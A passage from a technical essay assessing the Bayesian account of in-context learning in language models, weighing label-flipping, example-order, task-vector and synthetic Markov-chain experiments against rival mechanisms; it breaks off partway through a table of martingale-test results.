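The vector preserved about 80 to 90% of normal in-context accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% without examples or a vector. It could also override the prompt. When the examples called for the last item of a list but the vector came from a "first item" prompt, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

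Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built similar vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads. They tested six tasks, using only questions that the model could answer with ten examples. When the prompt had no examples, adding the vector raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8% to 84%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J, a smaller model, completed sentences of the form "The word x means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym of x from 1.5% to 55%.

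These results support the existence of a latent task in a limited sense, since for simple tasks one internal state can carry most of what the model needs from the examples. They do not show that a corresponding variable generated the training data. A task vector also may not be a posterior over tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the vector acts as a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. They predicted that such a vector would fail on certain one-to-one mappings too complex for one example to convey, and they confirmed this in language models.

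A latent task can also exist without a task vector. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* describes a network trained on strings of balanced brackets scattered among random symbols. The latent task was the bracket string, which the researchers sampled. But the network's internal state kept changing with the full history of brackets and never formed a compact summary of the task.

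The evidence suggests that a task's representation is not unique. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions as well as from examples. The two kinds relied on different, partly overlapping sets of attention heads, and using both helped more than using the example vector alone. "Translate into French" and a list of translated words may therefore describe the same task to a person but produce different internal states in a model. A successful vector doesn't show which tasks the training data contained or whether the examples were independent given the task, so coverage and independence remain untested.

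### What descriptions and examples contribute

Most real prompts describe the task in words, which could make up for missing examples or settle which of several tasks the writer means. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a description as a prior over tasks. Its specificity c is how precisely it locates the task, and its reliability p is the probability that it is about the right task at all. The prior given a description is then

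p × (the description's prior) + (1 − p) × (the prior without a description).

One way to measure a description's value is to count the extra examples that would reduce the prediction error by the same amount. In linear regression with d coefficients, a reliable description leaves an expected error of d/c. If little is known about the task beforehand, t examples leave an expected error of d/(t − d − 1). The two errors are equal when t = c + d + 1, so with d = 5 and c = 100, the description is worth about 106 examples.

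A small chance that the description is wrong removes most of this value. With p = 0.9, the description alone is worth fewer than five examples, however specific it is. Examples restore much of its value by showing whether it describes the right task. After 100 examples, the same description is worth another 83.5 examples.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked six language models to estimate a mean from noisy numbers. Some prompts also described the mean with a best guess and its standard deviation. For a Bayesian predictor, the most specific description was equivalent to 34.6 examples. None of the five models that could answer without writing out their reasoning got even a third of that benefit when they did so. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got the full benefit.

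When the prompt warned of a 10% chance that the description was wrong, the description's value to the Bayesian predictor fell to 5.0 examples. It would have been worth only 0.3 examples to a predictor that never used the numbers to check the description. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the Bayesian predictor when they used reasoning, but without reasoning the description was worth only about 1 example to them.

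The matches are good evidence that these models can use a stated prior correctly, but weaker evidence of implicit inference, because a model that reasons in writing can calculate the weighted average explicitly. The prompts also stated the kind of task and the precision of the description, which left little doubt about the latent task. An instruction such as "translate into French" includes no figure for its specificity or reliability, and Nguyen and colleagues say the next question is how well models infer these from realistic wording.

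## Explaining few-shot results after the fact

When a prompt includes a prior, anyone can calculate the Bayesian forecast before looking at the model's. But the best-known experiments on few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of examples, used general-purpose models and ordinary classification tasks for which nobody had specified a prior. Supporters of the Bayesian account explained several of the results afterwards, so it matters how much they could adjust the explanation to fit.

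### Accommodation and prediction

In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) defines accommodation as building a theory to fit a result. A theory predicts a result if it fits without having been built to, even if the result was already known. Astronomers knew about the slow drift of Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but the theory still predicted the drift if Einstein did not use it to construct the theory.

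Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the advantage of prediction in terms of overfitting. A flexible enough theory can fit the noise in the data along with the pattern, and then it will do badly on new data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) retells their example of two scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

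If we do know more, we can check for overfitting directly. The Akaike information criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log p(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a model with one parameter reaches a log probability of −22 and a model with five reaches −20. The second fits better, but the scores are −23 and −25, so we should expect the first to predict better. Once we have both scores, it no longer matters who predicted what. Hitchcock and Sober accordingly suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

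Others deny that prediction has any special value. John Maynard Keynes thought that theories proposed before the data are more credible because they usually have other reasons in their favour, not because of the timing. Colin Howson argued that setting a theory's free parameter to match the data makes the theory more specific, and so less probable before the data are considered. On this view, only fit and prior plausibility count, and simplicity is one source of plausibility. Dellsén even finds an advantage in accommodation, because researchers are less likely to have manipulated data to suit a theory that someone built later.

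The Bayesian account of in-context learning has several adjustable parts, so John Worrall's treatment of free parameters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, applies to it. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the fringes it makes after passing through two slits. If light is a wave, the fringes support that value for the wavelength, but they do not support the wave theory itself. The Bayesian account's core claim is that a model weights tasks by their posterior probability. Its free parameters are the list of tasks, the prior and the likelihood (how probable each task makes a given prompt). If someone used a result to choose these parameters, that result does little to support the core claim.

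### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The prompts normally had 16 examples. For nearly all the models, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with averages of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Performance with randomly labeled examples was usually still much better than with no examples.

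Other changes often did more harm. In most set-ups, replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, but had almost no effect when it predicted the input from the label. Removing either the inputs or the labels made the models do about as badly as they did with no examples, or worse.

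The Stanford AI Lab post by Sang Michael Xie and Sewon Min, who each led one of the two studies it combines, gives a Bayesian explanation. A prompt contains four kinds of evidence about its task: the inputs, the set of possible labels, the format, and the pairing of inputs with labels. Random labels remove only the evidence from the pairing and add some noise. If the other three still provide enough evidence, the model can identify the task as, say, sentiment classification, and use the pairing it learned in pretraining.

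This is a reasonable explanation, and it describes a real difference from ordinary supervised learning, which fails if the labels are random. The theory it draws on came before the result but does not imply it. Xie and colleagues' theorem assumes that a single concept in the prior generates every example, including its label, and random labels violate this assumption. The explanation therefore also requires the remaining evidence to outweigh the noise, and the post estimates neither. The post also says that correct labels "can still help" by providing more evidence, so a large drop in performance with random labels would have been just as easy to explain.

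The predictions of a Bayesian account can depend heavily on which tasks it includes. Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews with random labels, half of which happen to be correct, and a predictor considers two possible tasks. In ordinary sentiment classification each label is correct with probability 0.9, while in random labelling it is correct with probability 0.5. The labels have probability 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸ under the first task and 0.5¹⁶ under the second, so they are about 3,500 times more probable under random labelling.

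| Prior probability of random labelling | Posterior probability | Forecast for the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

All four predictors are Bayesian, but random labels barely affect the first two and reduce the last to little better than guessing. If we also allowed for reversed labels, some of these predictors would choose the wrong answer whenever most of the random labels were wrong. The Bayesian account therefore fits both a negligible effect and a large one, depending on how common random and reversed labels are in the prior.

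The correct label is the more probable one in every row, so all four predictors would have the same accuracy. Min and colleagues measured only whether the top answer was right, so they could have missed a large change in the predicted probabilities.

The language model GPT-J did better on arithmetic questions whose numbers were common in its training data. The post takes this as further evidence that models locate concepts learned in pretraining, but we would expect almost any statistical learner to do better on material it has seen more often.

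### Flipped labels

Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained further to use examples, kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

Reversing the labels in a prompt affects larger models more. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on six two-class tasks, so that, for example, positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Each prompt had 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score zero. With all the labels reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of small models changed little and often stayed above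 50%, while that of the original GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it.

The Bayesian explanation would be that small models have a strong prior for the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative", which larger models can overcome. If each label favours one task over the other by 9 to 1, as a 90% reliable label does, then 32 reversed labels favour the reversed task by about 3 × 10³⁰ to 1. To ignore them, a small model would need an even stronger prior for the usual meanings. But if each label counts for only 1.1 to 1, all 32 favour the reversed task by about 21 to 1, and a prior of 99 to 1 outweighs them. We cannot determine from the accuracy figures whether a model has a strong prior or treats labels as weak evidence.

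It is also unclear why model size matters, and the paper by Wei and colleagues leaves this open. They remark that larger models presumably have stronger priors, which should make their predictions harder to change with examples. If the larger models' predictions had changed less, stronger priors would have served as the explanation.

The three versions of PaLM, Google's model family, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters but were trained on the same data. They share one pretraining mixture and one posterior predictive, so the claim about the optimum cannot explain any difference between them. A Bayesian explanation of those differences has to give each size its own prior or likelihood.

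Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions, requires more adjustments to the Bayesian explanation. With reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. Yet the tuned models were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. To fit both results, the explanation must assume that instruction tuning strengthens the prior for familiar labels and also makes models learn more from each example. Wei and colleagues draw much the same conclusion without the Bayesian terms. It may well be correct, but it needs a separate adjustment for each result.

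### Following the forecast, example by example

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) looked at probabilities as well as accuracy. It tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt.

Random labels almost always lowered the probability a model gave to the right answer if the model could do the task with correct labels. The effect grew with the number of examples. On a film-review task, random labels worsened the forecasts of all four Falcon models but substantially reduced the accuracy of only one. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues underestimated the effect because they measured only the top answer, always used about the same number of examples, and tested few large models.

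This result does constrain the Bayesian account. If labels carry any information about the task, random labels should make a Bayesian's predictions worse on average. Only a prior under which labels are uninformative would avoid this, and that prior cannot explain another of the researchers' findings. All but one of the models learned to tell, better than chance, which of two members of the research team had written a private message, even though those pairings of messages and names could not have been in the training data.

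Kossen and colleagues also found that models learned a task fastest with ordinary labels, more slowly with arbitrary ones such as A and B, and slowest with reversed labels. This order follows from any prior that favours the usual meanings. Suppose the prior odds on the labelling used in the prompt are 99 to 1 for ordinary labels, 1 to 1 for arbitrary ones and 1 to 99 for reversed ones, and each example again multiplies those odds by 9. To give the prompt's labelling a probability of at least 0.8, the predictor needs no examples for ordinary labels, one for arbitrary labels and three for reversed labels. The opposite order would have been hard to explain, but any method that starts from the model's existing habits and adjusts them gradually would also give the observed order, so the result does not favour the Bayesian account in particular.

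Reversed labels also had a lasting effect that this simple predictor does not reproduce. Kossen and colleagues' models learned to follow reversed labels better than chance, but the models' forecasts levelled off at a lower confidence than with ordinary labels. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first but made no difference in the end. After 16 reversed examples, the simple predictor would be as confident as with ordinary ones, because the evidence would outweigh a prior of 99 to 1.

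A more complicated prior can accommodate the gap. If reversed labels in the training data were right only 70% of the time, the forecast would settle at 0.7 instead of 0.9. People may well reverse labels less consistently than they use them normally, but unless someone measures this in the training data, 70% is chosen only to fit the result. The gap might also close in longer prompts. Kossen and colleagues inferred that it was permanent because the curves had flattened by the time the prompt was full.

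### The order of the examples

A predictor that treats the examples as exchangeable makes the same prediction whatever their order. Yet Xie and colleagues reported differences in accuracy of 10 to 40% between the 24 orders of the same four GINC examples, and other researchers had found similar effects with GPT-3.

Supporters of the account can reply that the ideal predictor's answers for GINC can depend on the order of the examples, because the training text is not exchangeable. The theorem implies that, under certain conditions, the top answer becomes correct as the number of examples grows, whatever their order, but it does not determine how much order should matter after four examples.

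Order sensitivity therefore does not by itself refute the claim about behaviour, but the reply does not predict an effect of 10 to 40% either. GINC would allow a proper test. Because its concepts and transition probabilities are known, one could calculate the exact posterior predictive for every order and compare it with the network's predictions. The network's errors may account for part of the effect. Xie and colleagues used a four-layer transformer with a validation loss of 1.50, compared with 1.33 for larger ones, so it was well short of the optimum. In another test, with 64 examples, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 81 to 85% for the larger networks.

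Kossen and colleagues found order effects of a different kind. Some of their prompts started with ordinary labels and switched to reversed ones, some did the opposite, and some alternated. Even when the models had seen equal numbers of both, their predictions depended on which labels had come last. Bayesian inference with a suitable prior could have explained either this result or the absence of an order effect, because a Bayesian who thinks the task can change partway through a document should give more weight to recent examples, while one who thinks it stays the same should weight them all equally.

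Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, offer another defence. They accept that order sensitivity rules out an exact match with a Bayesian predictor that ignores order, and ask how much it increases log loss. The average KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast to the model's forecasts under different orders has two parts. One is the divergence to the average of those forecasts, and the other is the extra loss from using a single order instead of that average. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.6, and a model forecasts 0.5 under one order and 0.7 under another. The average equals the Bayesian forecast, so the whole divergence, 0.021, comes from using a single order.

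Sensitivity to the order of examples added little log loss for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from 2024, on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Averaging its forecasts over 16 orders reduced log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212, with no clear change in accuracy. The extra log loss was larger, at 0.104 per token, when the model had to read pieces of evidence in an arbitrary order. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.010 per token.

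The method can measure the size of the problem. It also bounds how much a nearly Bayesian model's forecasts can vary with order. If two random orders typically gave forecasts 0.4 apart, the average divergence from the Bayesian forecast would have to be at least 0.08. But the decomposition holds for any predictor, Bayesian or not. It can show that order effects add little error, which is compatible with the Bayesian account but doesn't explain why they occur.

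### When no examples work better than a few

GPT-3 sometimes did worse with one or a few examples than with none (zero-shot), including on the passage-completion test LAMBADA. Min and colleagues also report that, under one of the two scoring methods, a 13-billion-parameter model did significantly better on classification with no examples than with correctly labelled ones.

Xie and colleagues reproduced this effect in a variant of GINC with 12 concepts instead of five and more predictable transitions between hidden states. Accuracy first fell below the zero-shot level, then recovered as they added examples. They hypothesize that the structure of the prompt is distracting at first.

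Their theory provides some support for this explanation. The theorem includes a penalty for the jumps between examples, which should be larger when transitions are more predictable, because the jumps are then less probable. But the theorem is about prompts with unlimited examples. If each example changed the odds on the right concept by the same factor, accuracy would tend to rise or fall steadily. A fall followed by a recovery requires a harmful effect that does not keep growing as examples are added. Such an effect might arise because the test question comes at the start of a zero-shot prompt but directly after a jump in every few-shot prompt. As with order, an exact calculation on GINC could show whether this is enough to produce the fall. Without that calculation, the explanation fits both the usual improvement from the first example and the occasional decline.

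### Counting the free choices

| Finding | Bayesian explanation | Derived beforehand? | Free choices | Would the opposite have fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels barely reduce accuracy | Inputs, label names and format identify the task | No | Whether random labelling is a task; how much labels count | Yes |
| Larger models follow reversed labels | Their prior is weaker, or labels count for more | No | A prior and likelihood for each model size | Yes |
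| Random labels worsen forecasts | Labels are evidence about the task | No, but it follows if labels are informative | Size of the effect | Only if labels are uninformative |
| Reversed labels are slowest to learn | The prior favours usual meanings | No, but it follows from any such prior | Strength of the preference | Hardly |
| Confidence in reversed labels levels off | Reversed labels are less reliable | No | Reliability of each labelling | Yes |
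| Recent labels count for more | The task can change within a document | No | How often tasks change | Yes |
| Order changes accuracy | Examples depend on one another | No | Form of the dependence | Yes |
| Zero-shot sometimes beats few-shot | Jumps between examples distract | Only the penalty for jumps | Size and timing of the penalty | Yes |

By Hitchcock and Sober's standard, the problem with these explanations is that they are verbal, so we cannot calculate how well they fit or count their parameters. In that situation, it matters whether a theory predicted its evidence or accommodated it, and most of these explanations came after the results. Keynes and Howson would reach a similar verdict for a different reason, which is that each added assumption makes the whole explanation less probable.

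The explanations would be more convincing if the same assumptions had to explain several findings. For instance, researchers could use a model's response to random labels to estimate how much each label counts, then calculate how many reversed labels should change its answer. Some findings already look hard to explain together. If a model ignores 16 wrong labels without an extreme prior, each label must count for very little, so the model should also be slow to learn arbitrary labels.

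### Newer models

These label experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and their results are hard to extrapolate to the models of late 2026. Wei and colleagues found that labels affected larger models more, as did Kossen and colleagues, which suggests that random labels would now hurt performance more. But the main commercial models have also had extensive instruction tuning, which made PaLM less likely to follow reversed labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* may therefore be a poor guide to current models, though it is uncertain whether random labels would now do more or less harm. Researchers are still studying the conflict between the labels in a prompt and their usual meanings, as in *In-Context Fixation* (2026).

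The evidence on example order is somewhat more recent. Chlon and colleagues found measurable effects in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and traced much of the effect in Qwen2.5 to the model's position information. When they reset the position numbers at the start of each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21 on a task where order was irrelevant, although average log loss rose slightly. In small transformers trained from scratch on coin flips, order had no effect without position information. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models tested date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is still unknown.

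## Predictions that separate the account from its rivals

Much of the few-shot evidence fits any method that starts from old habits and adjusts them gradually. To support the Bayesian account in particular, researchers need prompts on which other accounts predict something different. It has three main rivals:

- **Gradient descent.** As the network processes a prompt, its layers carry out steps of error reduction on the examples, much as training does on the weights.
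- **Copying and averaging.** Attention finds earlier inputs that resemble the current one, and the forecast is a weighted average of what followed them. Induction heads are the simplest case.
- **Algorithm selection.** The network has learned several methods in training and uses the examples to choose among them.

All three are hypotheses about mechanism, so they conflict with the claim about behaviour only where they lead to different forecasts.

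### Where the forecasts coincide

In linear regression, they often don't differ. Suppose that the coefficients w have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the noise has variance σ². Apart from a constant, minus the logarithm of the posterior is

Σ (y − w·x)² / 2σ² + |w|² / 2τ².

Multiplying by 2σ² does not change which w makes this smallest, and gives

Σ (y − w·x)² + (σ²/τ²) |w|².

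Ridge regression minimises this quantity, with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The posterior is normal, so its peak is also its mean, which gives the best forecast under squared error.

Gradient descent can reach the same answer as Bayesian inference. In the earlier example, with one observation at x = 1 and y = 1.5, a noise variance of 0.25 and a prior variance of 1, the posterior mean of the slope was 1.20. Gradient descent on the ridge objective, starting from 0 with a suitable step size, gives 0.60, 0.90, 1.05 and 1.125, halving the remaining error each time. Without the penalty, gradient descent passes 1.20 on its way to 1.50, so stopping early can have the same effect as the penalty. A transformer that matches ridge regression could therefore be using either method. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*,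 cite earlier work in which transformers with one attention layer learned to perform one step of gradient descent on such problems.

Copying can also match Bayesian prediction. For example, a Markov chain might have four symbols, with every list of transition probabilities equally likely beforehand. If A has occurred three times and B followed it twice, the Bayesian probability of B after the next A is (2 + 1) / (3 + 4), or 0.43. An attention head that averages what followed the earlier As gives 0.67, and a later layer can lower this towards 0.25. Feder and Urbanke suggest that transformers make Bayesian forecasts in roughly this way, with attention collecting the counts and the other layers turning them into a forecast.

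### Mixtures of tasks

The predictions differ when the prior is not a single normal distribution. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on regression tasks with ten coefficients. The first coefficient was 3 in half of the tasks and −3 in the other half, and the remaining nine came from a standard normal distribution.

In a version with only two coefficients and no noise, the first coefficient is 3 or −3, and the second is standard normal. The prompt contains one example with input (1, 1), so its answer y is the sum of the two coefficients. The next input is (1, 0), so the correct answer is the first coefficient. By Bayes' rule, the odds on 3 against −3 are e^(6y) to 1.

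| y in the example | Bayesian average | Choose the likelier group | Best linear rule | Copy the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.60 | 4 |

The linear rule here is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each coefficient, set to match the mean and variance of the mixture. Its forecast is proportional to y, so it can exceed 3 even though the correct answer never does. Taking a fixed number of gradient steps on squared error from a fixed starting point also gives a forecast that is a straight-line function of y, so it has the same limitation. Choosing a group gives almost the Bayesian answer when the evidence is strong, but is overconfident when the evidence is weak.

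In the ten-coefficient experiment, the transformer's errors and the coefficients that Panwar and colleagues inferred from its predictions almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian average. The match held at every prompt length, including short prompts, where choosing one group would often have been a mistake. They conclude that a network need not first recognise the task and then solve it, because the posterior weights combine the two steps. The match counts against simple versions of all three rivals. A network could still run gradient descent from two starting points and weight the results by the evidence, but that would be one way of computing the Bayesian average.

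They also tested whether transformers have a built-in preference for simple functions. When all frequencies were equally common in the training functions, the network showed no preference for low or high ones. When low frequencies were more common, it favoured them after a few examples. When high frequencies were more common, it favoured those instead, which a fixed preference for smooth curves would not produce.

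But the networks stopped matching the Bayesian predictor on task families absent from training. When the training tasks were varied enough, the networks learned those new families, which a Bayesian predictor with the training prior would not do. Panwar and colleagues also saw networks generalise and later forget, as in the regression experiments on task diversity. They suggest that gradient descent might be a practical approximation to Bayesian inference, though their evidence is preliminary.

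### Numbers calculated from the training prior

Feder and Urbanke make the strongest case that the Bayesian account has predictions of its own. In one of four tests on networks they had already trained, they shuffled the labels and found a lasting error of the predicted size.

Apart from the coins, all their sources are Markov chains. Each token has a row of probabilities for the token that follows it. A number called the depth controls how uneven the rows are. To make a row of depth L, draw L random lists of probabilities, multiply them entry by entry, and rescale the result to add up to 1. At depth 0 all followers are equally likely, and greater depths concentrate the probability on fewer of them. The main sources are:

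- **Coins.** One network trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
- **Pairs with a known code.** Each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols that follow separate chains, as in the shuffled-label test.
- **Pairs with a hidden code.** There are 16 tokens, and the table that matches tokens to pairs changes with every sequence.
- **Shared base.** Some of the 64 tokens are popular throughout a sequence, and each row is a distorted copy of the same list of popularities. Which tokens are popular changes from one sequence to the next.
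- **Uniform base.** The rows have the same depth but no shared popularities.

Every sequence has new parameters, so a network can learn only the family and the prior from training. The Bayesian reference is given both, but not the parameters of the current sequence.

The hidden code already separates the account from simple copying. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian reference was 0.038 bits per token worse than an ideal predictor that knew the code and the transition probabilities. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs and only counted which token followed which was 0.124 bits worse than the ideal. Two-layer transformers performed close to this, at 0.143 and 0.134 bits worse than the ideal in two training runs. Eight-layer transformers with more training were only 0.040 bits worse in both runs. They must have used the pair structure in some way, although no network could check the roughly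 259 million distinct codes one by one.

The four tests, together with a comparison of the two coin networks, gave these results:

| Test | Quantity, in bits | Exact Bayes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin prior | Total saved by the right prior over 256 forecasts | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Shuffled labels, depth 1 | Excess loss after 1,024 tokens | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| Shuffled labels, depth 4 | Excess loss after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
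| One chain changes, depth 4 | Added loss after 1,024 tokens | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Both chains change, depth 4 | Added loss after 1,024 tokens | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| New token, shared base, depth 1 | Saved against a uniform guess, after 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| New token, uniform base, depth 1 | Saved against a uniform guess, after 64 tokens | 0 | −0.0004 |
| Token order, depth 0 | Gain from using order, after 32 tokens | −0.031 | −0.067, −0.061 |
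| Token order, depth 3 | Gain from using order, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

**Coin prior.** Both coin networks received the same sequences of flips, from coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8. The network trained on just those two biases had a loss 2.293 bits lower than the other's, almost exactly the difference between the two Bayesian predictors. If both networks had used the same fixed rule for averaging or smoothing the earlier flips, their losses would have been equal, because such a rule ignores the training prior.

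**Shuffled labels.** The long-run excess loss has a formula. If U and V are the two symbols that the old code assigns to the current token, and U′ and V′ are the next two, it is

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where H is entropy. This is the information about the next pair that a predictor loses by treating the symbols separately. The earlier figure of 2.237 bits is its value at depth 4, and at depth 1 it is 0.966. Both predictors were still slightly above these limits after 1,024 tokens. The lasting loss rules out copying what had followed the same label. But the proof shows that the best possible fit of two separate chains has this loss, whatever method finds it. Gradient descent on a two-chain model would end up in the same place, as would copying that treated each symbol separately. The limit therefore shows that the network kept assuming two chains, without showing that it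 used Bayes' rule to fit them.

The curves depend more on the prior before the limit, and the match was worse there. After 32 tokens at depth 4, the two-layer network's loss was 0.209 bits higher than the reference's. Four-layer networks with the same amount of training reduced the gap to about 0.062 bits.

**Changing chains.** One or both chains switched to new transition probabilities after 256 tokens, without any signal. Log loss adds across independent parts, so a Bayesian predictor should lose twice as much from two changes as from one. The paper's table lists a predicted loss of 0.345 bits and a measured loss of 0.350, but 0.345 is twice the transformer's own loss after a single change, so only the factor of two is a prediction. Feder and Urbanke accept that any predictor would show it if it treated the chains separately and alike. Comparing the transformer's losses with the reference's,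 in the table above, is a stricter test. Both predictors' losses were still elevated 768 tokens after the change, because a predictor trained on unchanging sources keeps counting the old tokens as evidence. A rule that gave recent tokens more weight would have recovered sooner.

**New tokens.** When a token appears for the first time, nothing has followed it yet, so there is nothing to copy. A Bayesian predictor can still use the popularity of other tokens on the shared-base source, but should guess uniformly on the uniform-base source. The transformers did both. A rival rule predicts each token according to how often it has appeared so far. On the shared-base source after 64 tokens, this rule was 0.05 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor at depth 1. At depth 8 it was 0.21 bits worse, while the transformers were about 0.01 bits worse. On the uniform-base source, the rule was 0.34 bits worse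 than guessing uniformly, so no fixed version of it fits both networks. Some of these averages come from fewer than 60 sequences, but the contrast between the two sources is far larger than the sampling error.

**When copying helps.** To measure the value of token order, Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on the same shared-base sequences with all tokens after the first shuffled, so it could learn how common each token was but not which tokens tended to follow which. They then gave both networks ordinary sequences and compared the difference in their losses with the difference between the full Bayesian predictor and one that ignores order. At depth 0, order carries no information in this source, so looking for patterns in it should increase the loss. At depths 2 and 3, using order should soon reduce the loss, and more so at depth 3. The transformers followed this pattern. A theory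 that transformers copy would also predict a benefit at positive depths, but not its size. The match was weakest at depth 0, where the transformers' extra loss from using order was about twice the Bayesian predictor's after 32 tokens.

For another comparison, the team saved every Bayesian forecast before running the transformer, so the forecasts were predictions in the strict sense. They compared how many tokens the Bayesian predictor and the transformer each needed to bring excess loss on the known-code source below 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 bits. The token counts were the same in six of twelve comparisons, and in the other six they differed by one step on the grid of tested lengths, or about 20%. At depth 4, for example, both first got below 0.1 bits at 725 tokens.

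Even these small networks do not always match their Bayesian references. The coin network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 did better than its reference on a coin with a bias of 0.4, with an excess loss after 256 flips of 0.130 bits, compared with 0.151 for the reference. When a coin switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips, the network adapted earlier than the reference and at one point was 0.174 bits ahead. These forecasts were better than the training prior allows, so they count against the account as much as worse forecasts would.

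These tests don't rule out gradient descent or copying as mechanisms, but they restrict the form each could take. Gradient descent would need the right model of the source, and copying would need the right smoothing and the right grouping of tokens. The training distribution determines what is right in both cases, and the Bayesian account calculates its forecasts from that same distribution. Feder and Urbanke's sources had at most 64 symbols and their networks at most 26 million parameters, and nobody can calculate the Bayesian forecasts for ordinary text.

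### Uncertainty in language models

With pretrained language models, researchers can at least compare a rival's forecast with a Bayesian one on simple numerical data. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 pairs of numbers from a noisy straight line and compared its probabilities for the next digit with two forecasts. The first was the full posterior predictive, which spreads out when there are few examples because the line itself is uncertain. The second came from ordinary least squares and treated the estimated line as exact. Gradient descent that ended in a single estimate would produce the second kind of forecast.

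After four examples, the 7-billion-parameter model was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the point-estimate forecast on 95% of prompts, by 0.65 bits on average. Its forecasts also tended to be wider where the Bayesian ones were. But it was still 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast, so the result is evidence against a bare point estimate but only weak evidence that the model matches the Bayesian forecast. The same team's comparison on coin flips is less informative. The models were closer to a Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency, but adding one to each count fitted them about equally well, and that rule is Bayesian under a uniform prior.

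### The martingale test

The main negative evidence on language models comes from the tests of the martingale property by Falck and colleagues. Formally, the property requires that, given n observations, the forecast for the next one be the same as the forecast for any later one:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k.

Exchangeable predictors have this property because swapping the next observation with a later one leaves every probability unchanged. The two-coin predictor passed this check earlier, but the predictor that favours whichever side is ahead fails it. After one head, it forecasts heads with probability 0.9. A sampled head leaves the forecast at 0.9 and a sampled tail lowers it to 0.5, so the average forecast for the following flip is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, which is below the original 0.9.

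Falck and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of artificial data: coin flips with biases of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, normally distributed numbers, and short sentences about patients who did or didn't have a symptom and a disease. Each prompt described the type of distribution, stated that the observations were independent draws, and listed 20 to 100 of them. The model then generated half or twice as many new observations, and the researchers repeated this up to 200 times. They checked whether the average changed between the first and second halves of the generated data, and whether earlier values predicted differences between later ones. For comparison, they ran the same checks on an exact Bayesian predictor with a very broad prior. The choice of prior had little effect on the range of results they counted as a pass.

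| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Coin flips, short continuations | Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly passed; GPT-4 failed at biases of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin flips, long continuations | Failures were more frequent |
| Normal numbers, mean −1 | Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 clearly failed; GPT-3.5 passed |
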